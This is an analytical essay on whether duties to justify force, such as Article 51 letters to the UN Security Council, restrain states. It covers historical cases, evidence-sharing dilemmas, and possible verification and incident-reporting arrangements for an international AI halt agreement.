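Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argue in *The New Sovereignty* (1995) that states mostly keep their treaties because they constantly have to explain themselves to one another. When a state seems to have broken a rule, the other parties ask about it, and the state nearly always offers a legal defence. The exchange clarifies the facts and the rule. If the defence convinces nobody, the government comes under pressure to change course. A government that expects this pressure has a reason to choose a policy it can defend. The theory works best when a state is honestly confused about a rule, since the Chayeses think that most breaches come from unclear rules or limited means, and few from deliberate cheating.

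Johnstone's *The Power of Deliberation* makes a similar case about international bodies such as the Security Council, where ambassadors defend their governments before diplomats and lawyers who know the rules and can recognize a bad argument. The political scientist Michael Doyle, who endorsed the book, summarized its view as "States debate the law more than they follow the law." On this view, the debate matters because governments use legal arguments to persuade each other and to explain themselves at home. They cannot use just any argument. The legal scholar Martti Koskenniemi, quoted in a review of *Talking International Law*, holds that the consensus among international lawyers determines which arguments are persuasive.

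Having to give reasons can restrain even an insincere government. Jon Elster, a political theorist who studied the assemblies that wrote the American and French constitutions, described a "civilizing force of hypocrisy". A selfish speaker in a public debate has to claim to serve the common good. Nobody will believe the claim if it matches the speaker's interests too neatly, and the speaker cannot drop it once it becomes inconvenient. For example, a government that wanted to cripple a rival's AI industry might say that large training runs endanger everyone. It would then find it awkward to refuse inspection of its own training runs.

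### How explaining could only supply excuses

Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, two American law professors, doubt that having to justify a decision restrains a state. In *The Limits of International Law* (2005), they treat most legal rhetoric between states as cheap talk, a term from game theory for a message that the sender gives up nothing to send. If an honest government and a dishonest one can both say "we acted in self-defence" just as easily, and both gain by being believed, listeners learn nothing from the statement. Governments still make such statements because a government that stayed silent would look worse than the rest. Goldsmith and Posner accept that talk can help states whose interests mostly agree, for example to settle which of two rules they will follow. States' interests usually don't agree that closely when one accuses another of cheating.

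*Legality Versus Legitimacy* (Chesterman, 2002) examines the legal debate over NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, particularly the arguments that governments could have made but didn't. Some of these omissions looked like oversights. To Chesterman, the debate as a whole suggested that governments saw international law as one policy justification among several.

Other critics blame the lawyers, who can make a bad policy easier to carry out. In 2002 lawyers at the US Justice Department wrote opinions that let the CIA use waterboarding and other harsh methods on prisoners, and CIA officials valued the opinions as protection against prosecution. Goldsmith later ran the office responsible and withdrew one of the main opinions, which removed some of that protection. But those officials feared an American criminal court, and a government that breaks a treaty seldom faces a comparable threat.

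The two accounts lead to different expectations about conduct:

| What to look at | If the duty restrains | If it only supplies excuses |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Officials drop some because they cannot defend them | Officials drop options only for military or political reasons |
| Scope and timing | The act shrinks or waits to fit the justification | The justification stretches to fit the act |
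| When the reasons appear | Before the decision, when they can still affect it | After the decision |
| Later conduct | Earlier reasons limit what the government does next | The government changes its reasons when it needs new ones |

Whether having to justify a decision restrains a state should be judged by the state's conduct, because nobody can observe its sincerity. Hanrieder (2011), in *The false promise of the better argument*, points out that scholars cannot know when genuine persuasion has occurred, and so tend to find it wherever they like the argument that won.

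### What psychologists found about individuals

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested a version of this question on individuals in a 1983 experiment. He gave people evidence about a man accused of murder. Some read the incriminating evidence first and others read it last. People who did not expect to explain their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they had read first. This effect disappeared among those who learned before reading that they would have to justify their view, but remained among those who learned this only afterwards.

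In a 1989 study, Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger asked people for their opinions on political questions and varied the audience. People who knew that their listener was liberal or conservative moved towards the listener's view. Those who did not know the listener's views considered more sides of the question. People who had stated an opinion before reflecting mostly thought of ways to defend it.

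Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research and drew the conditions together. People are most likely to think hard and criticize their own reasoning if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to account to an audience that:

- has views they do not know,
- wants an accurate answer,
- cares how they reached it more than what it is,
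- is reasonably well informed, and
- has a legitimate reason to ask.

These conditions are demanding, and hard thinking does not always lead to better judgment. Tetlock told Beck in an interview for The Atlantic that accountability "virtually always influences how people make decisions, but it's not always good." Some accountable people take more notice of irrelevant details because they try to use all the information they are given. Hall (2015) lists other harms that researchers have linked to accountability, including wasted resources, flawed performance evaluations and more stereotyping by age.

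### Why governments may behave differently

People at work may also respond differently from people in a laboratory. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy with staff from several agencies. Having to account for their choices could lead them to stress whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, and did not always lead them to favour the most accurate information.

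A government looks more like the agencies than like Tetlock's participants. Ministers usually know what their party, allies and opponents want to hear. Several people make the decision together, and often someone else writes the explanation. A diplomat who drafts a letter to the United Nations after an air strike may think carefully about it, but it is too late for that to affect the decision to strike.

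Officials do sometimes work under better conditions. In the 1970s, the American agencies that reviewed intelligence before Washington raised a suspicion with the Soviets had to explain themselves before the government had accused anyone. Their readers were well informed, and some had their own reasons for doubt. These conditions are close to those Lerner and Tetlock recommend, although no experiment has tested whether findings about students apply to cabinets.

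### What a state must report after using force

Article 51 of the United Nations Charter contains the main reason-giving duty for the use of force. It preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. Measures taken in self-defence "shall be immediately reported" to the Council.

*The Article 51 Reporting Requirement for Self-Defense Actions* (Green 2015) explains that the drafters meant the report to help the Security Council take over, by telling it about the fighting quickly and giving it some information for judging the self-defense claim. But Article 51 does not specify what a report must contain. The French text, which is equally authentic, requires only that states bring their measures to the Council's notice. In 1958 Britain reported its intervention in Jordan in a speech to the Council.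 Nearly all states now send a letter, which the UN publishes.

The duty therefore fails Lerner and Tetlock's first condition by design, because a state reports what it has already done. It does not have to ask for anything or wait for an answer.

Failing to report can weaken a state's case in court, but only slightly. In the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the United States had justified its support for Nicaraguan rebels as collective self-defence, on behalf of neighbours it said Nicaragua had attacked. It had sent the Council no report. The Court held that a missing report does not make force unlawful under customary law, but can help show whether the state "was itself convinced that it was acting in self-defence". It added that the United States had itself cited a missing report against another state's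 claim of self-defence. This is the kind of constraint Elster describes, in which a government's earlier reasoning is used against it. But the American defence failed mainly on other grounds, and the United States had by then stopped taking part in the case.

### More letters, but few readers

States often failed to report during the Cold War, though less often than scholars once believed, and they reported much more after the mid-1980s. The judgment may have contributed to the increase, since sending a letter takes little effort and avoids the inference the Court drew. The Security Council also became more useful once the Cold War ended, which gave states another reason to write to it.

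Green and a research assistant found exactly 200 reports from 1998 to 2013. To estimate how many there should have been, Green took a Swedish database of armed conflicts and removed purely internal fighting and operations that the Council had authorized. That left about 141 claims of self-defence, compared with 169 in the previous sixteen years. Reports outnumbered claims because some states report every incident in a long conflict, so dividing one number by the other doesn't give a compliance rate. Green also warns that the estimate of 141 is rough, because no database records the legal claims states make.

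States have continued to send repeated letters. By 19 March, less than three weeks after the war began, Qatar had sent nine about Iranian attacks on its territory, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Qatar Sends Ninth Identical Letter to UN, UNSC Regarding Iranian Aggression* (2026). Just Security's *The United Nations in Hindsight* (2025) reports that Mexico counted at least 78 invocations of Article 51 between 2021 and February 2025.

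*Quantum of Silence* (Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum, 2019), a paper for Harvard Law School, includes the fullest catalogue of reports, covering apparent Article 51 letters from October 1945 to the end of 2018. Researchers can search it by country, date or the kind of attacker a state said it faced, and can follow how one government's reasons changed over decades. However, it contains only cases in which a government sent a letter.

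Many states that use force do not report it to the UN Security Council. Sievers and Daws (2019), in *In 2018-19, cleavages widen over self-defence reported to the Council*, found eight clear reports in nearly two years, and two Israeli letters that might count. Israel's former army chief had said that his forces struck targets belonging to Iran or its allies "thousands" of times without claiming responsibility. Only eleven of the 75 partners in the American-led coalition against Islamic State had sent letters to the Council. When India bombed a site in Pakistan in 2019, it called the strike a "non-military pre-emptive action" and did not claim self-defence. It sent the Council no letter about that strike or about its much larger operation in Pakistan in May 2025.

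A state that does write to the Council gets little scrutiny. Its letter does not automatically lead to a meeting, and the Council has no practice of reviewing the claims in such letters. Sievers and Daws quote a Mexican diplomat who did not know whether the Council did anything "beyond acting as a filing office". Other governments mostly keep quiet too. Lewis and colleagues conclude that most conduct and most legal positions on the use of force draw no visible public response. Mexico (2025) insists that this silence does not amount to agreement, and blames the silence largely on the Council's lack of openness about the reports.

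Russia showed how little the duty to report under Article 51 demands. When it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it sent the UN Security Council a letter that referred to the article and attached, as its explanation, a speech President Putin had given that day.

### Two American letters about Iran

The United States has reported two attacks on Iran since mid-2025. On 22 June 2025 it bombed three nuclear sites, and it wrote to the Council five days later. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (2025) names the sites and says the aim was to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium. It describes Iranian attacks on Israel and on American forces over many years and asserts that "peaceful measures were exhausted", but it does not claim that Iran was about to attack.

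On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger war. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) came ten days later and is vaguer than the earlier one. Its three stated aims are protecting American forces, keeping the Strait of Hormuz open to shipping, and protecting allies. It identifies no targets and does not mention the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, whose compound was among the places hit. It also omits the aim of toppling the government, which Just Security's *The United Kingdom’s Use of Force Against Iran* (2026) lists among the stated objectives of the war.

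Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer who helped to draft earlier letters of this kind, criticized it in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026). His main objections concern what a claim of self-defence needs:

- The letter does not specify which Iranian attack on Israel the United States was answering.
- It lists attacks by groups that Iran supported, without explaining why the law should treat these as attacks by Iran.
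- It refers to the "imminence" of the threat but supports this with events going back to 1979.
- It repeats that peaceful measures had been exhausted, although Omani mediators had said shortly before the attack that technical talks would continue the following week.

Finucane opposed the war, and a two-page letter is not a full legal defence. The American government may also have had intelligence that it did not want to publish. But anyone can check most of these omissions by reading the letter, and secrecy does not explain why it leaves out a round of talks that the mediators had announced publicly.

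The two letters also bear on whether earlier reasons limit later conduct. In March 2026 the United States called the new war "the latest stage in the ongoing international armed conflict" that it had reported in June 2025, so the first letter helped to justify the second attack. Finucane answers that the American defense secretary said in June 2025 that the strikes had led to a ceasefire ending the war. He also recalls that in 1981 the United States joined the rest of the Council in condemning Israel's attack on an Iraqi reactor, and said that a state's capacity to harm another was not enough to justify force against it. The earlier statements gave critics something to quote, as the theorists of restraint would expect, but did not stop the bombing.

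Michael Waltz, the American ambassador, signed the March letter and sent it to the president of the Security Council, a post he held that month.

The UN Security Council can respond to a letter when its members want to. The following day it adopted *Resolution 2817 (2026)*, after considering a letter from Bahrain, on behalf of the Gulf states, about Iran's attacks on them. But the United States could have vetoed any resolution against its own strikes.

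### The attacks that leave no letter

This record cannot establish that justification has no effect, because it leaves out the cases where the effect would have been greatest. A government that considers an attack, finds that it cannot justify it and gives up has nothing to report. If the restraint theorists are right, their best evidence is missing from the Harvard catalogue and every other collection of letters.

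Suppose a researcher finds 40 letters from one decade in which governments justify attacks (the numbers here are invented). The governments might have considered 100 attacks and dropped 60, many for lack of a good justification, or considered 45 and dropped five because of bad weather. The letters would be the same in either case, so they cannot show whether having to justify an attack restrained anyone. Better-written letters would not settle the question either. Governments would probably have dropped the attacks that were hardest to defend, which would raise the average quality of the letters even if nobody had thought harder about them.

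A letter can still show that the duty to justify did not restrain a state in a particular case. When a government attacks and then offers a justification that most lawyers reject, the need to justify evidently did not stop it. In this way, the two letters about Iran show that the duty did not stop the United States in 2025 or 2026, but not whether it has stopped other governments, or the United States at other times.

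To find evidence of restraint, a researcher has to look at what happened before the decision. The useful records are minutes and recordings of meetings, lists of options, and dated drafts of legal advice. Memoirs also help, though those by lawyers may overstate how much the law mattered. The strongest evidence would be a document, written before the outcome was known, in which a minister rejects a plan because the government could not justify it.

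### Inside the decisions on Cuba, Suez and Iraq

Such records exist for the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when President Kennedy secretly recorded many of the discussions. After American aircraft found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, many of his advisers at first favoured bombing them, but Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine. Because the air strike never took place, there is no Article 51 report on it.

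Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser during the crisis, argued in *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (1974) that the law had influenced the choice of a quarantine over an air strike. The US government needed a justification that its neighbours would accept, so it asked the Organization of American States to approve the quarantine before it began, and limited it to offensive weapons. It also avoided relying on Article 51 of the UN Charter, partly because other states could have used the same argument later. But the risk that an air strike would start a nuclear war was reason enough not to bomb. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had advised Kennedy to bomb, denied that the matter was a legal issue. Chayes's evidence that the law shaped the quarantine is stronger than his evidence that it helped prevent an air strike.

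British records from the Suez crisis, by contrast, suggest that having to justify a decision can produce an excuse rather than restraint. In 1956 Prime Minister Anthony Eden wanted to retake the Suez Canal from Egypt by force. The Foreign Office's legal adviser, Gerald Fitzmaurice, thought this would be illegal, so Eden largely kept him out of the discussions and relied on a more favourable opinion from the lord chancellor. Britain and France then secretly agreed with Israel that Israel would attack Egypt and that they would step in, supposedly to separate the two sides. They had this false public reason ready before the war began. Requiring a government to state its reasons early is therefore not enough to restrain it if nobody outside the group making the decision can question them.

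Just before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a late demand for a justification led the British attorney general to drop the doubts from his legal advice. On 7 March he advised that a "reasonable case" existed for war without another Security Council resolution, but that getting one would be the safest course. The head of the armed forces, whose troops were already in the Gulf, wanted a plain answer. Within a week the attorney general had decided that the better view was that the war would be lawful. In 2016 the official inquiry into the war called the way the government had settled the legal basis "far from satisfactory". The episode resembles what Tetlock saw in people who had already committed themselves.

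### The British bases in 2026

Britain's decisions on Iran come closest to a recent case of a legal justification limiting what a government did. Under a longstanding agreement, the United States must ask before it uses British bases for its own operations. Drone Wars' *Use of Fairford for Strikes against Iran* (2026) cites a Times report of 19 February 2026 that Britain was blocking their use for strikes on Iran. British media attributed the refusal to the attorney general's advice. Britain risked sharing responsibility for an illegal attack if it helped.

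Iran responded to the strikes by attacking targets across the Gulf, including airports and hotels in countries that denied taking part in the war. On 1 March Prime Minister Keir Starmer let the Americans use British bases for a "specific and limited defensive purpose", destroying Iranian missiles before launch (UK Government, *PM statement on Iran*, 2026). The government published a summary of its legal reasons the same day (UK Government, 2026). According to the summary, Britain was defending allies who had asked for help, and the bases could be used only against missile facilities involved in strikes on those allies. Britain's own letter to the Council followed on 9 March and referred to requests from at least three Gulf states (Orakhelashvili, *Diego Garcia, Hormuz, and all that*, 2026).

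This fits quite well with the view that having to justify a decision restrains a state. Britain rejected one option, allowed a narrower one and gave its reasons at the time. But Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) doubts that anyone could tell in each case which Iranian missile sites had targeted the Gulf states and which had targeted Israel or American forces. American pilots might also find it hard to accept that they could attack weapons that threatened Qatar but not weapons that threatened their own colleagues. The House of Commons Library's *Lebanon and the end of UN Interim Force in Lebanon’s mandate* (2026) records that on 20 March Britain extended the permission to sites that Iran was using to attack ships in the Strait of Hormuz. The government described this as self-defence of the region too, which it may have been, but the justification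 had still broadened within three weeks.

The law's role in the first refusal is also uncertain. Starmer may have feared Iranian retaliation or remembered how the Iraq war damaged an earlier Labour prime minister. Asked in Parliament when he had first given advice on the war, the attorney general declined to answer, citing a convention that covers advice which "may or may not have been given" (Hermer 2026, *Iran*). The published summary does not settle the question because, as Middle East Eye pointed out, it did not address the legality of the first American and Israeli strikes. Although the British government was unusually willing to explain itself, it gave public reasons only for what it allowed, so the record does not show whether the law restrained it.

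The refusal did not prevent the war, but another government's lawyers could consider the plan before the bombers flew, and their objection meant that the United States had to begin without the bases. Readers of an Article 51 letter cannot review a plan beforehand or restrict it in this way.

### When to ask, and who should read the answer

Timing is the easiest of these conditions to write into a treaty. A government that has to finish its reasons before it acts can still change its mind, and a long delay before reporting gives it time to find better reasons. Ten days was enough for the United States to fit its account to a war already under way. If secrecy is a concern, a treaty could let a state deposit its reasons under seal before acting and have them opened later, so that other parties could compare them with its public reasons. This would make it harder for the state to change its reasons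 afterwards, though it would not have exposed the Suez plot, because the British could have deposited the same false story.

Choosing who should hear the justification is more difficult. A public statement, like the one drafters have proposed for enforcement under an AI agreement, reaches people whose views the government mostly knows already, and it may harden the government's position. Elster saw the same risk in the public debates of the French assembly, whereas the Americans in Philadelphia had met in secret and could change their minds without embarrassment. A private hearing before officials or allies who have not taken a side is more likely to make a government reconsider. Such a hearing works best if those officials or allies control something the government needs, as Britain did with its bases.

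An audience that hears a state's reasons in private may also be friendly to that state, so someone else must eventually be able to examine them. A court can do this if the state has accepted its jurisdiction. Otherwise, parliaments, inquiries and other treaty parties have to do it, and they need the original papers. The Iraq inquiry had those papers, but it reported thirteen years after the invasion.

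## How much evidence must an accusing state show, and to whom?

A state that accuses another of breaking a treaty will persuade few governments without evidence, but showing the evidence may expose a spy or tell the accused what to hide. It can partly avoid this problem by giving the evidence to an international body that checks it in confidence and publishes only its conclusions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) partly works this way, and member states shared more intelligence with it once it could protect what they gave. But the accused often cannot see the evidence, and Iran and Russia have both objected to that. Under an AI halt agreement, chip counts would be fairly easy to share, but proof of what a new system can do might help rivals build one.

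### Why a bare conclusion persuades nobody

In October 1962 the United States published its photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba. The photographs won President Kennedy support at home and helped unite other countries against the Soviet Union. But a CIA memorandum the following March concluded that the Soviets would now "know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future".

The political scientists Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, call this a disclosure dilemma. The accuser gains if others believe it, but loses if the accused learns how it found out and changes its behaviour. The accused may arrest a human source, or cover a site it now knows a satellite is watching. Sometimes the accuser decides the loss would be too great. In 1978 American officials had clear signs that Pakistan had misled them about a secret nuclear weapons programme. They recognized that publicity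 would help other countries act, but kept quiet.

An accusing state can compromise by publishing its conclusion without the sources, but Carnegie and Carson see two problems with this. Others often need the missing details to check the claim. The accuser also nearly always has a stake in the outcome, so a government given only the conclusion may reasonably suspect manipulation. The United States had this trouble with the 9M729 because it released its evidence slowly.

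An accusing state can sometimes disclose its evidence without losing the ability to collect more. A poor country, for example, may learn that a satellite is watching its nuclear plant but lack the money to move the plant underground.

With AI, disclosing evidence could also spread the forbidden technology. Suppose a state claims that a new training method has produced a system that can do AI research without human help, and describes the method to prove that the halt trigger has been reached. It would then be telling every rival how to build such a system.

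### A vault for other states' secrets

Carnegie and Carson think an international body can ease the dilemma by acting as a "bank vault". The accuser gives its evidence to a few authorized staff, who compare it with other sources. The body then publishes its findings without the sensitive details. For this to work, the body needs secure storage and a reputation for neutrality.

A system for storing sensitive evidence does not have to be perfectly secure for states to use it. One official told Carnegie and Carson that member states expected a few countries known for cyber espionage to get into some of his organization's systems. Member states still used those systems because most other countries could not get in. That would be less reassuring under an AI halt agreement, where the accused state might be one of the countries best at breaking into computers.

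Carnegie and Carson (2019) tested the theory on nuclear weapons in *The Disclosure Dilemma*. They compiled new data on states' disclosures of intelligence and studied all known cases of nuclear proliferation. When the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, member states shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities in the world fell, according to a summary by PoliSciData.

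Both results fit the theory, but much else changed at about the same time. Carnegie and Carson write that the end of the Cold War made the IAEA's reforms politically possible, and it may have made states more willing to share intelligence even without the reforms. The agency also wanted more intelligence. *Intel Inside* (Hibbs 2012) explains that the IAEA began to concentrate on hidden facilities after the 1991 Gulf War, when it learned that Iraq had concealed a huge weapons programme from its inspectors. The fall in undeclared facilities is even harder to interpret, because nobody can count the ones that stayed hidden.

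States will not share all their intelligence, even with an agency that can keep it secret. Carnegie and Carson expect states to report on their rivals and protect their friends, and outsiders usually cannot tell what a state has held back. An AI agency that relied on American and Chinese intelligence might learn a great deal about data centres in those two countries but very little about those in allied countries.

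### What each audience can check

| Audience | What it can check | What it cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| The accused alone | Whether the accuser has its facts right, since the accused knows its own programme | How the accuser knows, unless it reveals its sources |
| A small commission of governments | Whether the accused's answer fits the treaty and the members' own intelligence | Anything at the site, if it has no inspectors |
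| A technical secretariat with cleared staff | Whether the evidence matches inspections, satellite images and other states' reports | What the accuser removed or never handed over |
| The public | Facts in the open, and whether the argument makes sense | Whether a secret document is genuine |

The accused state can correct a mistake faster than anyone else, and can also make the best use of a warning. If the accuser shows its evidence only to that state, other governments have just two conflicting accounts to rely on.

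An accusing state can show more of its evidence to a small group of friendly governments. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States gave its NATO allies a classified briefing on al-Qaeda's responsibility to persuade them to invoke the alliance's promise of collective defence. But the governments an accuser trusts are often not the ones it needs to convince. In an example from Carnegie and Carson, the United States might show raw intelligence to Britain and Australia but need the votes of Ghana and Estonia on the IAEA's Board of Governors.

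The public is the hardest audience to inform properly. In 2012 officials from a country critical of Iran leaked to the Associated Press an Iranian document with calculations of a nuclear weapon's explosive yield. Hibbs thought the IAEA had probably seen it already, and that too little was known about the document for it to strengthen the case against Iran. Newspaper readers had no way to judge whether it was genuine.

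Publicity can also harm the rule the accuser wants to defend. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, argue that exposing violations often weakens international rules, because other states learn that cheating is more common than they thought and see it as a greater threat. A public accusation of secret AI training could therefore lead several governments to resume their own training before anyone had checked the claim.

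### Evidence that Iran could not see

In *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices*, Jenkins quotes Tariq Rauf and Robert Kelley, two former agency employees, on how intelligence reaches the agency. A government usually gives its material to an assistant of the director general or to the head of the safeguards department, or it holds a closed briefing at its embassy. There is no set procedure for showing the material to the accused state or to the Board. Hibbs writes that governments degrade sensitive evidence, such as photographs, before giving it to the agency, which makes it harder to authenticate.

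The agency has judged for itself whether the intelligence it was given was genuine. In 2003 its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, concluded that intelligence about renewed nuclear work in Iraq was not. In 2011 his successor, Yukiya Amano, judged that intelligence about Iranian work on nuclear weapons was authentic, and published his findings. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, credits that assessment with persuading the European Union to adopt harsh sanctions.

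Iran never saw all of the material behind the accusation. Jenkins mentions factual errors in the documents that nobody has satisfactorily explained, and a journalist's report that the documents reached German intelligence through an exile group hostile to the Iranian government. He has no proof of fabrication but thinks the accusers had motives for it. A government in Iran's position can deny such evidence, but it can hardly show that a document is false without seeing it.

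In 2014 Russia's representative, Grigory Berdennikov, said that the IAEA should disclose the origin of any information it had not collected through its own inspections, and defend it in open discussion at the Board. This would give the accused state a fair hearing, but few governments would hand over intelligence on those terms. Rauf and Kelley prefer what they describe as the practice of the chemical weapons and nuclear test ban organizations, in which the accuser presents its case to an executive council and the accused replies. The accuser can choose what to reveal, but it has to reveal enough to convince the council.

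Inspections are a better solution, because inspectors can replace secret evidence with evidence of their own. Acton (2014) describes intelligence agencies and international inspectors as complementary, because the agencies are better at finding the first signs of hidden activity and the inspectors have the legitimacy to visit a site and confirm or disprove the allegation. The accusing state then has to share only a lead, such as a location, and the inspecting body can publish what its inspectors find there.

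This takes time and cooperation. Iran and the IAEA agreed in August 2007 on a plan to clear up the outstanding questions, but the agency did not issue its final assessment of the possible weapons work until 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*. In May 2025, after a separate investigation lasting years, the IAEA concluded that three Iranian sites had belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. It found "no credible indications" of a current one, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*. RUSI's *Implications of Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility* reports that after the attacks on those sites the next month, the Iranian president accused the agency of "presenting false reports". Showing Iran more of the evidence might have made that accusation harder to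 sustain, but by then Iran had much larger grievances.

### Do secret reasons discipline anyone?

Some evidence will never leave the accusing government. Deeks argues in *Secret Reason-Giving* that officials still make better decisions if they have to justify them to one another in confidence. When a proposal passes through several agencies, officials there can criticize and rewrite it. Those who cannot overrule a decision can still carry it out slowly or withhold their help, and they will expect similar cases to follow the same reasoning. Officials also know that their papers may leak or that a later administration may read them. A former CIA lawyer described applying a "Washington Post test" to covert operations, asking how the American public would react if it learned of them.

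Having to give reasons may be a very weak discipline, an objection that Deeks, an American law professor, takes seriously. Readers may share the writer's views or feel unable to object, as happened with the Justice Department's opinions on harsh interrogation. The reasons can also be nearly empty. An American official who classifies a document may cite only the number of a clause in the rules. Since outsiders cannot tell a real review from an empty one, an assurance that experts have examined the evidence may give them false comfort.

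Deeks argues that secret reasons are better than none, but accepts that public reasons are nearly always better. Her case rests on officials' incentives and on examples, so it does not show how often a secret review stops a bad decision. But it does suggest that international staff, whose reputation depends on being right, should read the evidence before one government accuses another of breaking an AI halt.

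### Which evidence about AI could a state share?

In a dispute over AI, the accused state has secrets to protect, as does the accuser. The accused's most valuable secrets are its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model.

| Evidence | What it can show | What sharing it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | How large a training run a site could support | The size and location of data centres |
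| Power use | When the chips were working, and how hard | Little about the model itself |
| Model evaluations | What a model can do | Training methods or weights, if the test is insecure |
| Staff testimony | What the chips were used for, and on whose orders | The witness's identity, and trade secrets |

Chip counts are the easiest evidence to share. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could start at once by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. With future chips, response times to signals from servers around the world might instead show roughly where each chip is. That would disclose less than a visit, but a government that extracted a chip's secret key could fake the chip's location. An accuser that suspects an undeclared data centre would still need another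 way to find it, such as a supplier's records.

Power readings reveal few secrets, but they are weak evidence because a government hiding a training run could try to make its power use look like that of permitted work. Scher and Thiergart expect that inspectors would struggle to tell the two apart without some access to the code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a stronger check, in which the verifier reruns samples of the declared work on computers that both sides have secured, and uses sensors to estimate whether the declared work accounts for all the computing.

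Model evaluations are harder to share safely. In principle, a protected area of a chip could run only tests that both sides had approved, without revealing either side's secrets to the other. The tester would also have to confirm that it had the right model and not a weaker substitute. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. They also warn that the science of evaluation is at an early stage, so even a secure test might not measure the capability the treaty covers.

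A test protects secrets best if it reports only whether the model complies. Baker and colleagues note that a longer report would be more informative, but even a few kilobytes could leak an algorithm or some of the training data. Governments distrust intelligence reports that give a conclusion without evidence. A yes-or-no result also comes without evidence, but it should be more persuasive because both sides can examine the test before it runs. A state making a halt claim could use the same method to show that its own model had reached the trigger, without explaining how it trained the model.

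Staff can explain what a machine was doing and why. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, all from 2023 and 2024. They propose that employees regularly visit, in private, an office that the verifier controls. All visits would be the same length so that a whistleblower would not stand out, and the two sides would agree in advance on what the verifier could ask. But a government could confine a secret project to a few loyal people, and may need fewer as AI systems take over more of the engineering. If only three people knew a fact, publishing it could identify the witness.

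Most of the technical methods need years of development, so an early agreement would rely heavily on inspectors, witnesses and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues note that intelligence is harder for third parties to verify. They suggest that a country with weak intelligence services might trust the United States to watch China, and China to watch the United States, because each has an interest in catching the other. That could work for detecting violations, but this interest also gives other countries a reason to doubt either state's accusations against the other.

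When the evidence is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues would have the accused disclose more in stages. The verifier first asks for clarification and then concentrates its ordinary checks on the suspect site. If doubts remain, the tests can report more detail, and inspectors might eventually read the code. A government could abuse this by making false accusations to get at a rival's secrets. A treaty could discourage that by requiring the accuser to show the secretariat stronger evidence at each stage. A plausible lead might justify a question about a data centre, but reading the code should require much stronger evidence.

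## What procedures have been proposed or set up for AI?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The channel does not cover claims that an AI halt has become necessary or that someone has violated one, and no halt agreement exists yet. The most detailed draft of such an agreement gives an accused state five days to answer a complaint. But the same draft lets any party sabotage or bomb a data centre on "credible evidence" that it assesses for itself, without first making a complaint.

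### A channel for AI incidents

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. Stanciuc (2026) reported the next day, in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, that the proposal left out controls on chip exports and that Beijing had not said whether it would accept it.

President Xi visited the United States later that week. On 25 September the White House announced that he and President Trump had agreed on a dialogue about AI and a communication channel for incidents (Hürriyet Daily News, *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*). The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The dialogue was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super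 intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), so the channel seems to rest on announcements.

Those announcements came mainly from the American side. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two governments had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. A Chinese-language report from the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix TV, 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), described the speech a little more cautiously, as expressing an American hope of building a risk-notification channel with China. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner,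 but in Phoenix's account he talked about trade, science and managing differences and did not mention the channel. The difference in wording between the two reports is thin evidence of a disagreement, but it suggests that the channel was still being planned in mid-November.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) paraphrases Bessent as saying that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. It reports that public statements do not explain who would staff the channel, what happens after an alert, or how serious an incident must be before a government should report it.

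If that is right, each government would report on itself. This could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If a Chinese model spread through American computer networks by accident, for example, Beijing could explain quickly that it had not launched an attack. But the channel would not give Washington a right to ask about a suspicious data centre, whereas the Vienna Document lets a worried state ask for an explanation. Silence would also be hard to interpret, because a government that sent no warning might have had no incidents or might have judged an incident too minor to report.

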